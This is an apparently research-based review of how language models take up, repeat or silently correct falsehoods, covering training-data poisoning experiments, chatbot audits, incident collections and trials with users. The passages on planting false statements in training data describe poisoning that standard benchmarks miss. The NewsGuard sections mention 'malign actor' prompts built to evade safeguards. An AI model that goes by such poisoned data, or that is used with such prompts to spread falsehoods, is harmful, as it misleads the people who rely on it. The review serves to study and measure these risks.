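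The survey uses "victims" to mean systems that rely on language models to verify information, such as automated fact-checkers. If a fact-checker retrieves a planted page, it may confirm the false claim it was supposed to catch. Wei and colleagues found less research on this role than on the other two, although it is increasing. They want evaluations to go beyond fixed accuracy scores and estimate the risk to the wider information environment within a stated budget. The budget matters because models have made it cheap to write many versions of a falsehood, and EchoNet shows that many versions can succeed even when a single version fails.

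### False documents in training

Falsehoods absorbed from training data count as originated by the model, but researchers can also plant them and track their effects. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) describes an experiment in which medical misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers rose by 4.8% while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would not have noticed the increase.

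Direct questions about the planted falsehood can also mislead an assessor. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 false statements for each country. For comparison, they trained the same models on true statements in the same positions. They tested both versions with direct questions and a game.

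In the game, a simple program has to pick a country's capital from eight city cards. It sends the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and picks the card that best fits the answers. The program's rule never changes, so any change in its choices comes from the model's answers.

On the direct questions, the models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. In the game, however, false training raised the share of boards on which the program picked the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The game's rules explain part of this gap, because the program can correct one wrong answer out of seven. But the gap was already present in the individual answers. On single questions that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model favoured the false side only 42.4% of the time, compared with about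 28% after truthful training.

A model can also pass the direct test and still make worse decisions. After training on 500 false statements per country, two small models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. In the smaller model, those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the choice changed from the true capital to the false one. In these cases, the training had weakened the model's preference for the true capital without reversing it.

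False training also increased other errors. Using answers from Google's Gemma-2-9B, the program picked the right card on 88.1% of boards after truthful training and 61.7% after false training, a drop of 26.4 points. Only 10.3 of those points came from picking the planted capital. When some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the best match may be a third city. An assessor who counted only the planted falsehood would therefore miss most of the drop in accuracy.

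Tian and Rizoiu also used a real case. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson, but police had actually taken legal action against 183 people over fire-related matters and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a model on the misleading posts, corrected versions or neutral text, then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

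In 15 of 36 answers after training on the misleading posts, the model claimed that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. These are small numbers, and the results varied a lot between training runs. Most of the claims came in answers to prompts that did not mention arson. The model still claimed arson arrests in answers that no longer contained the inflated figure of 183, so a check for that figure would have missed them.

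### When correcting a falsehood is the error

Models sometimes correct a text they should reproduce. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who writes that Confucius was an American philosopher of the Civil War period. A teacher asks a model to summarise the student's work, and the summary describes Confucius as a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period. The description is true, but the teacher will not learn that the student made a mistake.

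To measure this, Li and colleagues took 1,000 Wikipedia texts and replaced some of the names of people, places and other things with plausible wrong ones. They asked models to summarise the texts, rephrase them or answer questions based on them. They counted a silent correction whenever a model's output contained the original name but not the replacement.

In summaries, GPT-4o silently corrected 5.35% of the replaced names, about twice the rate of the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Larger models usually know more facts, which gives them more opportunities to make this error. GPT-4o corrected 11.81% of the replaced names in the first quarter of a text and 0.97% in the last quarter. The rates are low partly because summaries leave out many names, so the rate among the names they mention must be higher.

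A rule against passing on falsehoods therefore doesn't work for every task. A translator of witness testimony has to keep the witness's mistakes, and a fact-checker has to state a false claim accurately in order to refute it. The same applies to some medical records. Suppose a patient's notes say a nurse gave 500 mg of a drug whose usual dose is 50 mg. Repeating the number could mislead the next doctor if the nurse made a typing error, but a summary that silently changed it would hide an overdose if the patient really received 500 mg.

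The summariser cannot determine which happened, so it should report the dose as written in the notes and point out that it is unusual. In *Known Good, Known Bad*, a proposal for testing AI judgement in science, Lavinda (2026) treats openly identifying an error, silently correcting it, and building an analysis around it as separate outcomes. A test that only checks whether the final answer contains the falsehood would score the first two the same.

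Lavinda tried the method on the free version of ChatGPT in July 2026 with five faulty sets of chemistry data and one correct set. ChatGPT caught three of the five errors when asked for an ordinary evaluation, and the other two after the user reported that a teaching assistant had found something wrong. In one of those cases it recognised a mistake in the units but kept a wrong conclusion it had drawn from them. It also raised unfounded concerns about the correct data. Six conversations are too few to estimate rates, but they show why a tester needs correct inputs as well as faulty ones, since a model that questioned everything would catch every planted error.

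Li and colleagues roughly halved silent corrections by telling models to use only the given text, not their own knowledge. But a model needs its own knowledge to notice that a blood test does not exist, so the same instruction could make it more likely to accept the fabrications that Omar and colleagues planted. An assessor who tries a new prompt should measure both silent corrections and accepted fabrications, because reducing one may increase the other.

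### How many outputs would be false?

An acceptance rate does not tell anyone how many of a product's outputs will be false, because that also depends on how many of its inputs are false. Let *p* be the share of inputs that are false, *a* the share of false inputs that the model accepts, and *e* the share of true inputs on which the model makes an error of its own. If the model produces no false output when it rejects a false input, the share of false outputs is

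*F* = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *e*.

The table shows the results for 10,000 inputs to a hypothetical model that accepts 30% of false inputs and makes an error on 2% of true ones.

| Share of inputs that are false | False outputs from false inputs | False outputs from true inputs | All false outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 198 | 228 (about 2.3%) |
| 5% | 150 | 190 | 340 (3.4%) |
| 20% | 600 | 160 | 760 (7.6%) |

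The same model produces more than three times as many false outputs in the last row as in the first, and the best way to reduce them also changes. With 1% false inputs, halving the error rate on true inputs would reduce false outputs from 228 to 129, while halving the acceptance rate would reduce them only to 213. With 20% false inputs, halving the acceptance rate would help more, reducing false outputs from 760 to 460, compared with 680 for halving the error rate on true inputs. The two sources of error produce equal numbers of false outputs when 6.25% of inputs are false.

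Even the ranking of two models can depend on the share of inputs that are false. Suppose a second model accepts only 10% of false inputs but makes errors on 4% of true ones, perhaps because it wrongly "corrects" some of them. With 1% false inputs, about 4.1% of its outputs are false, compared with 2.3% for the first model. With 20% false inputs, its rate is 5.2%, compared with the first model's 7.6%. The two models are equally good when about 9% of inputs are false, so an assessor who doesn't know the share of false inputs cannot say which model is safer.

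The values of *a* and *e* come from tests of the model, and *p* comes from the system. This division is a simplification, because in the experiments *a* also changed with the instructions, the apparent source of a claim and the number of times the claim appeared. A developer could report separate acceptance rates for official records, anonymous web pages and repeated claims, and a product maker could use the rates that best match the product. The formula also understates the problem if false inputs often lead to other wrong answers, as they did in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*.

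A hospital can estimate *p* by checking a sample of its records against the patients themselves. Estimating *p* is much harder for a public chatbot, where it is the share of false pages among those the chatbot's searches return. This can be far higher than the share of false pages on the web, as it was in Pan and colleagues' experiment. It also varies with the questions people ask, and anyone trying to deceive the chatbot can raise it by publishing more false pages. Audits of commercial assistants with web search measure the combined effect of *p* and *a*, but usually cannot separate the two.

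## Assistants in public use: audits and incident reports

Auditors test a finished product as a whole by asking a public chatbot or search engine a fixed set of questions. Other researchers start from reported failures, or incidents, and try to work out what went wrong. Both groups study real products, but in an audit the person asking is a tester who already knows the answer.

### NewsGuard's monitor

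NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly audits how chatbots handle false claims in the news. According to its method page, *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts choose ten false claims that are spreading online and put each one to every chatbot in three ways. An "innocent" prompt asks about the claim neutrally, a "leading" prompt assumes it is true, and a "malign actor" prompt tries to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for evading its safeguards. The analysts mark each answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. An answer that repeats the claim with only a caveat urging caution counts as misinformation.

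NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard attributed the rise to web search. In August 2024 the chatbots declined 31% of the prompts, while a year later they answered all of them, sometimes using unreliable websites.

The chatbots also debunked more of the claims, 65% in August 2025 compared with 51% in August 2024. In a press release, NewsGuard (2025) acknowledged that its broader failure rate, which counts refusals as failures, had fallen from 49% to 35%. But among the prompts that the chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose from about 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%. As with the models that declined requests for references, whether the chatbots improved overall depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

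A year-on-year comparison also depends heavily on the months chosen. The table includes the first edition, from MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*, and two editions from the summer of 2025, from Talbot and Olson's *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025) and NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

| Edition | Repeated the claim | Did not respond | Debunked the claim |
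|---|---|---|---|
| First edition, 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Between July and August 2025 the false rate rose by 15 percentage points, almost as much as in the whole year that NewsGuard reported on. Between the first edition and July 2025, it had fallen by a third. NewsGuard uses new claims in each edition, and some months have harder ones. Each edition has about 300 answers but only ten claims, so one claim that is unusually hard to check can affect about 30 answers.

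The figures for individual chatbots are even weaker evidence. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that the false-answer rate for Google's Gemini rose from 7% to 17%, which is a change from two false answers to five in 30 prompts.

NewsGuard has since moved to quarterly editions. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that the 11 chatbots it tested in January 2026 repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. That is lower than in August 2025, but it is not good evidence of a trend because the monthly rates varied so much.

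NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results. It supplies data that AI developers use to fine-tune their models and build safeguards. It has launched its own news chatbot, which it promotes with the 35% figure, and it plans to charge the chatbot's most frequent users. The company benefits when rival chatbots look unreliable, and it chooses the claims used to test them, though none of this makes the figures wrong.

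### The dispute over the Pravda network

In March 2025 NewsGuard published a separate audit, *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, about Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that republish material from Russian state media and other sources. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024 but had very few readers; one of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard concluded that the network was publishing for the software that collects pages for chatbots, a tactic known as "LLM grooming".

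The auditors asked ten chatbots about 15 of the network's false claims in the usual three ways, for a total of 450 answers. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of the answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real response in the rest.

The 33% figure does not measure the network's influence. Of the 450 answers, 151 (33.55%) were false. Only 56 of the 450 linked to one of the network's false stories, so at least 95 of the false answers had no such link, and some answers that cited Pravda were debunks. A chatbot can use a page without citing it, and two of the ten never cite sources, so the network may have influenced more answers than the links show. But Pravda copies its claims from elsewhere, and the chatbots could have found them there.

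In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticised NewsGuard's audit and reported a smaller one of their own. They objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of prompts or its coding scheme, had used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and had treated claims that chatbots flagged as disinformation the same as claims they repeated. The last objection is hard to assess because NewsGuard's rules have a separate category for debunks but count a claim repeated with a caveat as misinformation.

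For their own audit, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok on a single day in April 2025. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five closely matched stories that had appeared only on Pravda sites. The researchers asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, giving 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 14 of those came from Gemini. Eight percent of all answers referred to a Pravda site.

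Several differences in design could account for much of the gap between 33% and 5%. NewsGuard tested more chatbots and included prompts from users who wanted propaganda. The two studies also worded the same question differently. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, which makes it easier for a chatbot to say no.

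The timing differed too. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* argues that later tests give different results because chatbots start to cite debunks once these are online. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard had published debunks of several of the claims. This argument is convincing, but NewsGuard's defense of its malign prompts as realistic is weaker. Malign users do exist, but a propagandist who asks for a false article and gets one has not been misinformed. A rate that combines those answers with the ones that mislead ordinary users describes neither group.

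The two groups also disagree about why Pravda pages turn up. Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", subjects with so few reliable pages that a search returns whatever exists. Nearly all 34 references to the network came in answers to narrow or obscure questions, and most came from Copilot. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if the network had succeeded in grooming the models, the references should have appeared across all kinds of question.

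This is good evidence that voids matter, but it doesn't rule out deliberate manipulation. The obscure stories were on the web because the network had put them there, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a void on purpose. Their result counts most clearly against the idea that Pravda has changed models' answers in general. It is compatible with the network publishing millions of pages and succeeding only where nobody else has written anything. If so, blocking the network's sites would help until new ones appeared, and reliable reporting on neglected subjects would help for longer.

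Among the 30 answers that cited Pravda without supporting the claim, only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. About a third presented the site's story as one side of "conflicting reports". The 5% rate of outright support therefore excludes some answers that could mislead a reader.

### Chatbots compared with ordinary search

A chatbot's failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing how people would have fared without it. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is unusual in providing a comparison. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions about false Chinese, Iranian and Russian narratives to six chatbots and four search engines. Half of the questions were neutral, half were leading, and none were malign.

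The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. They left false narratives unchallenged less often than the search engines did. A search results page failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. Someone could still click on a false link on a page that passed, so the comparison probably understates the chatbots' advantage on these questions.

The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than the ordinary links beneath them. Google's summaries debunked the narratives most of the time, while Microsoft Bing's usually did not. Two products that combine a language model with web search can therefore behave very differently.

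Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links. The objection about rarity is fair, and it applies to the laboratory experiments and every audit built from known falsehoods. The value of context depends on where it appears. For example, Meta's chatbot attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned the lack of official confirmation only in the sixth paragraph.

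After NPR shared the failed questions, Microsoft's search engine stopped producing summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its answers. Anyone who repeated the test would now get better results, even if the products did no better on questions nobody had reported.

### Sources, quotations and news answers

Some auditors examine the sources that assistants cite. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested four assistants on 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, the war in Ukraine, US politics and local matters. They asked about each claim in six ways, three as a fact-checker and three as a user who believed the claim. They looked up the cited websites in databases of credibility ratings and left out sites with no rating.

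| Assistant | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Conversations citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% |

Only about 2% of GPT-5's rated sources were non-credible, but it cited 20 sources per conversation on average, compared with six for Perplexity, so disinformation sites appeared in roughly one GPT-5 conversation in seven. A longer list of sources gives readers more chances to encounter a non-credible one, though it might look more thorough.

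Settings mattered as much as the choice of product. 85.8% of GPT-5's sources were credible with its "thinking" mode on, compared with 69.8% with it off. The user's viewpoint made little difference. The task was probably easier than answering the Pravda questions, since a fact-check of every claim was already online. The ChatGPT models cited at least one fact-checking site in about 89% of conversations.

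An assistant can draw on a credible source and still give an inaccurate answer. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC had journalists compare assistants' answers with their sources. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 real audience questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of fact from opinion.

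At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems, at 20%. The 45% can include correct statements with missing or irrelevant links, so it is not a rate of false answers. The questions asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Most users would not ask for this, and it may have led some assistants to credit a broadcaster with things it had not reported.

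The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome. They lose readers and viewers to AI assistants, want more control over the use of their work, and were judging how the assistants treated it. Still, they published many of the answers with explanations of the errors, so readers can check those judgements. They also reported that the share of the BBC's own answers with significant problems fell from 51% in the first round, with answers from December 2024, to 37% about six months later. The assistant versions and some methods changed between the rounds, so the size of the fall is uncertain. *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, July 2026) still quoted the 2025 results.

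An assistant's ranking depends on what the audit measures. Gemini had one of the lowest rates of repeated false claims in NewsGuard's August 2025 test, at 17%, but the highest rate of significant problems in the EBU study, at 76%. Perplexity had the second-highest rate in NewsGuard's test, at 47%, but the fewest significant problems in the EBU study and the most credible sources in the study by Vykopal and colleagues. Much of Gemini's poor result in the EBU study came from sourcing, as all four assistants had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, between 18% and 22%.

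### Tracing a false answer to its origin

An auditor who has the answer and its cited sources can sometimes tell whether the product made up a false claim or repeated it from a source. In a 2026 test, NewsGuard asked in Mandarin how many people in Taiwan had signed a petition to impeach the president. DeepSeek falsely answered that more than a third of the population had signed, citing an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The article made the same claim, so the chatbot most likely repeated it.

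News sources rated as reliable can also supply falsehoods. In June 2025, six of 11 chatbots tested by NewsGuard repeated the false claim that flight data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. Talbot and Olson describe how the British newspaper *The Telegraph* and the Australian site News.com.au, which NewsGuard rates 75 and 100 out of 100 for reliability, had both spread the story. Both scores are above the minimum of 60 for sources in NewsGuard's own chatbot. That chatbot also uses a list of known false claims, but the list helps only after someone has checked the story.

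When the BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity attributed statements to a trade union and the city council that were not in the articles it cited. According to the EBU report, evaluators could not find the statements anywhere else either. Invented quotations like these are about the strongest evidence an outsider can get that a product originated a falsehood.

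A falsehood based on an outdated source is harder to classify. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" and cited a BBC article from 2006. If the article was correct when the BBC published it, the falsehood originated with the model, which treated an old report as current news. A quick check would still find nearly the same sentence in the source.

In other cases, the answer does not contain enough evidence to show why it was wrong. In May 2025, weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that he was the current pope. The Wikipedia page it cited was about Yle and did not mention him. The model may have relied on training data from before his death, or it may have used an old article that it did not cite. The sources a product displays can differ from those the model used.

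Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries, according to NPR. A small fraction of those claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked citations. To find out where the uncited claims came from, an auditor would need the company's record of the pages the model received. Alyukov and colleagues want companies to explain how chatbots use sources and to give researchers more access for audits.

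### Collections of incidents

Incident reports can reveal failures that audits miss because nobody thought to test for them. For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported AI failures, and from social media and news sites. They kept an incident only if it involved a text chatbot or similar product, could harm the deploying organisation, and came with credible evidence, including all or much of the conversation. This left 68 conversations, and the published collection adds a corrected version of each, for a total of 136.

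They sorted the failures into ten hazard categories, and a conversation could belong to more than one:

- misinformation and fabrication
- interaction disconnect, such as ignoring what the user has just said
- operational disruption, such as a user tricking a chatbot into making unauthorised offers
- unsettling interaction
- conduct that damages the company's brand
- criminal conduct
- violence and toxicity
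- bias and discrimination
- privacy violation
- misguidance of vulnerable people

Misinformation and fabrication made up more than a third of the incidents, but only 5% of the entries in expert catalogues. The next two largest categories each made up about 10% of the incidents.

Le Jeune and colleagues attributed 76% of the incidents to flaws in the model, 15% to deliberate abuse and 9% to other technical faults. They concluded that the limits of language models themselves are the main risk for companies that deploy them. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears, because they usually had only a published conversation, without the system's instructions or the pages it had retrieved. In one case, BlenderBot, a Meta chatbot that could search the internet, called the Dutch politician Marietje Schaake a terrorist. A reader of the conversation cannot tell whether the model invented the accusation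 or misread a web page. Another case, Microsoft's Tay from 2016, predates the language models discussed here.

They also tested whether ten moderation systems would have caught the failures. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 12% of the harmful conversations, and Microsoft's flagged 49%. These filters are meant to detect content such as hate and violence, and they cannot recognise a false statement without a reliable source to compare it with. General models did better when the researchers gave them the ten categories. GPT-4o flagged 90% of the harmful conversations, but it also flagged about 8% of the corrected versions.

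*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) classifies 499 publicly reported incidents by the kind of failure, the harm and the people affected. It finds that most arose from the way people used the technology, and that the harm often reached people other than the user. Its conclusion about causes differs from that of *RealHarm* but does not necessarily contradict it. The larger collection covers generative AI in general, including fake images and voices that people made to deceive others. *RealHarm* includes only conversations in which a chatbot misbehaved, so it was always likely to attribute most of the harm to the model.

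Neither collection can provide a rate of incidents per use. Le Jeune and colleagues warn that companies keep some incidents private and that their collection is not a quantitative benchmark. A screenshot of a rude chatbot spreads easily, but a patient who follows bad advice may never learn that it was bad. Errors by the hospital's summariser would probably stay in the hospital's own records. No one counts the uses that went well, either. If reported incidents doubled in a year while use tripled, reported incidents per use would have fallen by a third.

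Audits and incident reports also overlap. The OECD's incident monitor lists NewsGuard's August 2025 audit as an incident, under the title *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year* (2025). Citing the audit and the incident count as separate evidence would count the same answers twice.

Professional bodies can use incidents without treating them as statistics. ECRI, a US non-profit that investigates medical device safety, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots in health care first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. In one of its tests, a chatbot wrongly approved placing an electrosurgical electrode over a patient's shoulder blade, which could cause burns. The ranking is ECRI's judgement about what hospitals should deal with first. It shows that people who investigate medical accidents take the hazard seriously, not that chatbots injure more patients than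 the devices lower on the list.

### Three cases

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline, two New York lawyers filed a brief in March 2023 that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and received the answer yes. When the court asked for copies of the decisions, the lawyers submitted texts that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. ChatGPT could not search the web at the time, so the falsehoods clearly originated with the model, and the lawyers relayed them to the court without looking the cases up in a legal database.

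Google's AI summaries relayed a falsehood in May 2024. A user searched for how to stop cheese sliding off pizza, and the summary suggested mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce. Readers traced the advice to a joke posted on the forum site Reddit 11 years earlier. Its author had not meant to deceive anyone, and human readers could see that it was a joke. The summary left out the forum, the author and the tone, so the joke looked like a cooking tip. Gemini made a similar mistake in the EBU study when it used a satirical radio programme as evidence about Elon Musk.

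A model with no web search might never have suggested glue, so the error here came from retrieval, which is the usual remedy for invented answers. Google responded by limiting the use of satire and of posts by ordinary users in its summaries. This did not require retraining the model, because the fault lay partly in the choice of pages.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. This was false, and the origin of the statement is still unknown. The answer linked to a page that said the airline did not give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay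 about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

Collections of language-model failures, including *RealHarm*, cite this case, but Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. A language model may have originated the falsehood by misreading the correct policy, or relayed it from an outdated document. The conversation took place in the month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may instead have used prewritten answers and no language model. The tribunal did not need to know how the chatbot worked, because it held the airline responsible for everything on its website. An engineer trying to prevent another false answer would need to know, in order to decide whether to correct a document, change the model or rewrite a script.

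## Whether tests of a model predict what happens with users

A chatbot auditor already knows the right answers, so the audit cannot show how the chatbot would affect a person who doesn't. Measuring that effect requires experiments with people, which are much rarer than tests of models.

### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) divides the evaluation of a risk into three layers. Capability evaluation examines the technology itself, mostly through its output. Human-interaction evaluation examines people using it, and systemic-impact evaluation looks for effects on institutions, the economy and the natural environment. Each layer covers more context than the last, but assessors can work on all three at once.

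Misinformation is the worked example. At the capability layer, an assessor measures how often the output is factual, either by comparing it with a reference such as Wikipedia or by having raters check whether sources support it. The assessor also estimates how credible the output is and how much it matters to society, since some false output, such as a realistic video of a cat scuba diving, is unlikely to fool anyone.

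At the human-interaction layer, the assessor measures whether false output deceives people and whether it changes their beliefs or behaviour. Labels on fake content may also make people trust unlabelled content more. At the systemic layer, the assessor tracks trust in the media across a population, or the share of false synthetic material in what people read. Weidinger and colleagues point out that such effects can be forecast earlier but measured only after people have used the technology widely for some time.

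Suppose a public chatbot invents a side effect for a drug. A capability test measures how often the chatbot does this. An experiment with users shows whether they believe the claim and stop taking the drug, and national prescription records might show whether many patients have stopped.

In *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, a summary of the framework, Weidinger and Isaac (2023) report that 85.6% of the evaluations their group found tested capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. The count includes evaluations of images and sound and dates from October 2023, so the shares may have changed. One likely reason for the imbalance is that software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, while an experiment with people needs recruitment, payment and ethical review.

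### A randomised trial of medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues compared how well models performed alone with how well people performed when using them. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten written medical scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose a level of care on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

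The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. One group used OpenAI's GPT-4o, one used Meta's Llama 3, and one used Cohere's Command R+, which searched the web before answering. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and they mostly used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios and the same questions directly to the models.

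On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as these participants and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. These figures imply that the control group still named one less than half the time.

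The comparison of conditions may exaggerate the gap between models and people. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and the scoring did not penalize wrong guesses, so longer lists were more likely to be correct. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The choice of care allowed just one answer, and the gap on that question was much smaller, around 12 percentage points. For Llama 3 it was not statistically significant.

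### Where the conversations went wrong

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows how much was lost before the models made their suggestions and how much after.

| Group | Model alone named a relevant condition | Model mentioned one in conversation | Relevant conditions per participant's answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
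| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Control | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

The models' responses included a relevant condition much less often in conversation than when the prompt gave the full scenario. The researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model.

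Participants then left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in at least about two-thirds of conversations, and participants included one in their answers in at most about half of those cases. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

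Some of the failures were model errors. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and also gave the Australian emergency number.

But much of what went wrong involved no false statement. A message can omit a symptom and still be true, and a user can ignore a true suggestion. An assessor could perfectly measure the falsehoods a model originates and relays and still miss these failures. The failures also complicate the argument that accurate models are dangerous because people rely on them, since many of these participants did not adopt correct advice.

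### Exam questions and simulated patients

Trials with people are slow, so a faster test that predicted their results would be useful. Bean and colleagues tried two such tests. They first gave the models 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions. Scores on these questions were largely unrelated to participants' results in the matching scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

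The researchers also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to play a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real participants. They also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either in all ten attempts or in none. Their scores weakly predicted which scenarios would make it hard for real participants to choose a level of care, but did not predict which would make it hard to name a condition.

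Each of these comparisons uses only ten scenarios per model, so the estimates are imprecise and could have missed a moderate relationship. The trial also included only three models, too few to show whether models with better test scores generally help their users more. The table above gives some reason to doubt that they do, since Llama 3 did best alone, Command R+ mentioned relevant conditions most often in conversation, and GPT-4o's users named the most. Some of these differences may be due to chance.

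### Newer models and more expert users

The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now well behind the best available. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether their users would do better. The participants were also imagining an illness. Real patients can notice new symptoms and have more reason to be careful, but they may be frightened or in pain.

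People with some training can benefit much more from a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial that randomly assigned 68 students to work with or without a language model. Students with a model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of students with a model made the correct diagnosis, while none of the others did.

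The results differ sharply from those of the British trial, but the two trials also used different participants, cases and scoring. One plausible explanation is that medical students know which findings to report and can recognise a good suggestion, while the public struggled with both. The diseases may also matter, because the British scenarios involved common conditions that an ordinary web search handles fairly well, which leaves a model less room to help.

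A model could ask users for important facts they leave out. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that training makes this less likely, because it teaches a model to continue the text it has and not to notice what is missing. This reasonably describes the first stage of training, but in later stages developers can reward a model for asking questions, and some models in the British trial did ask for more information.

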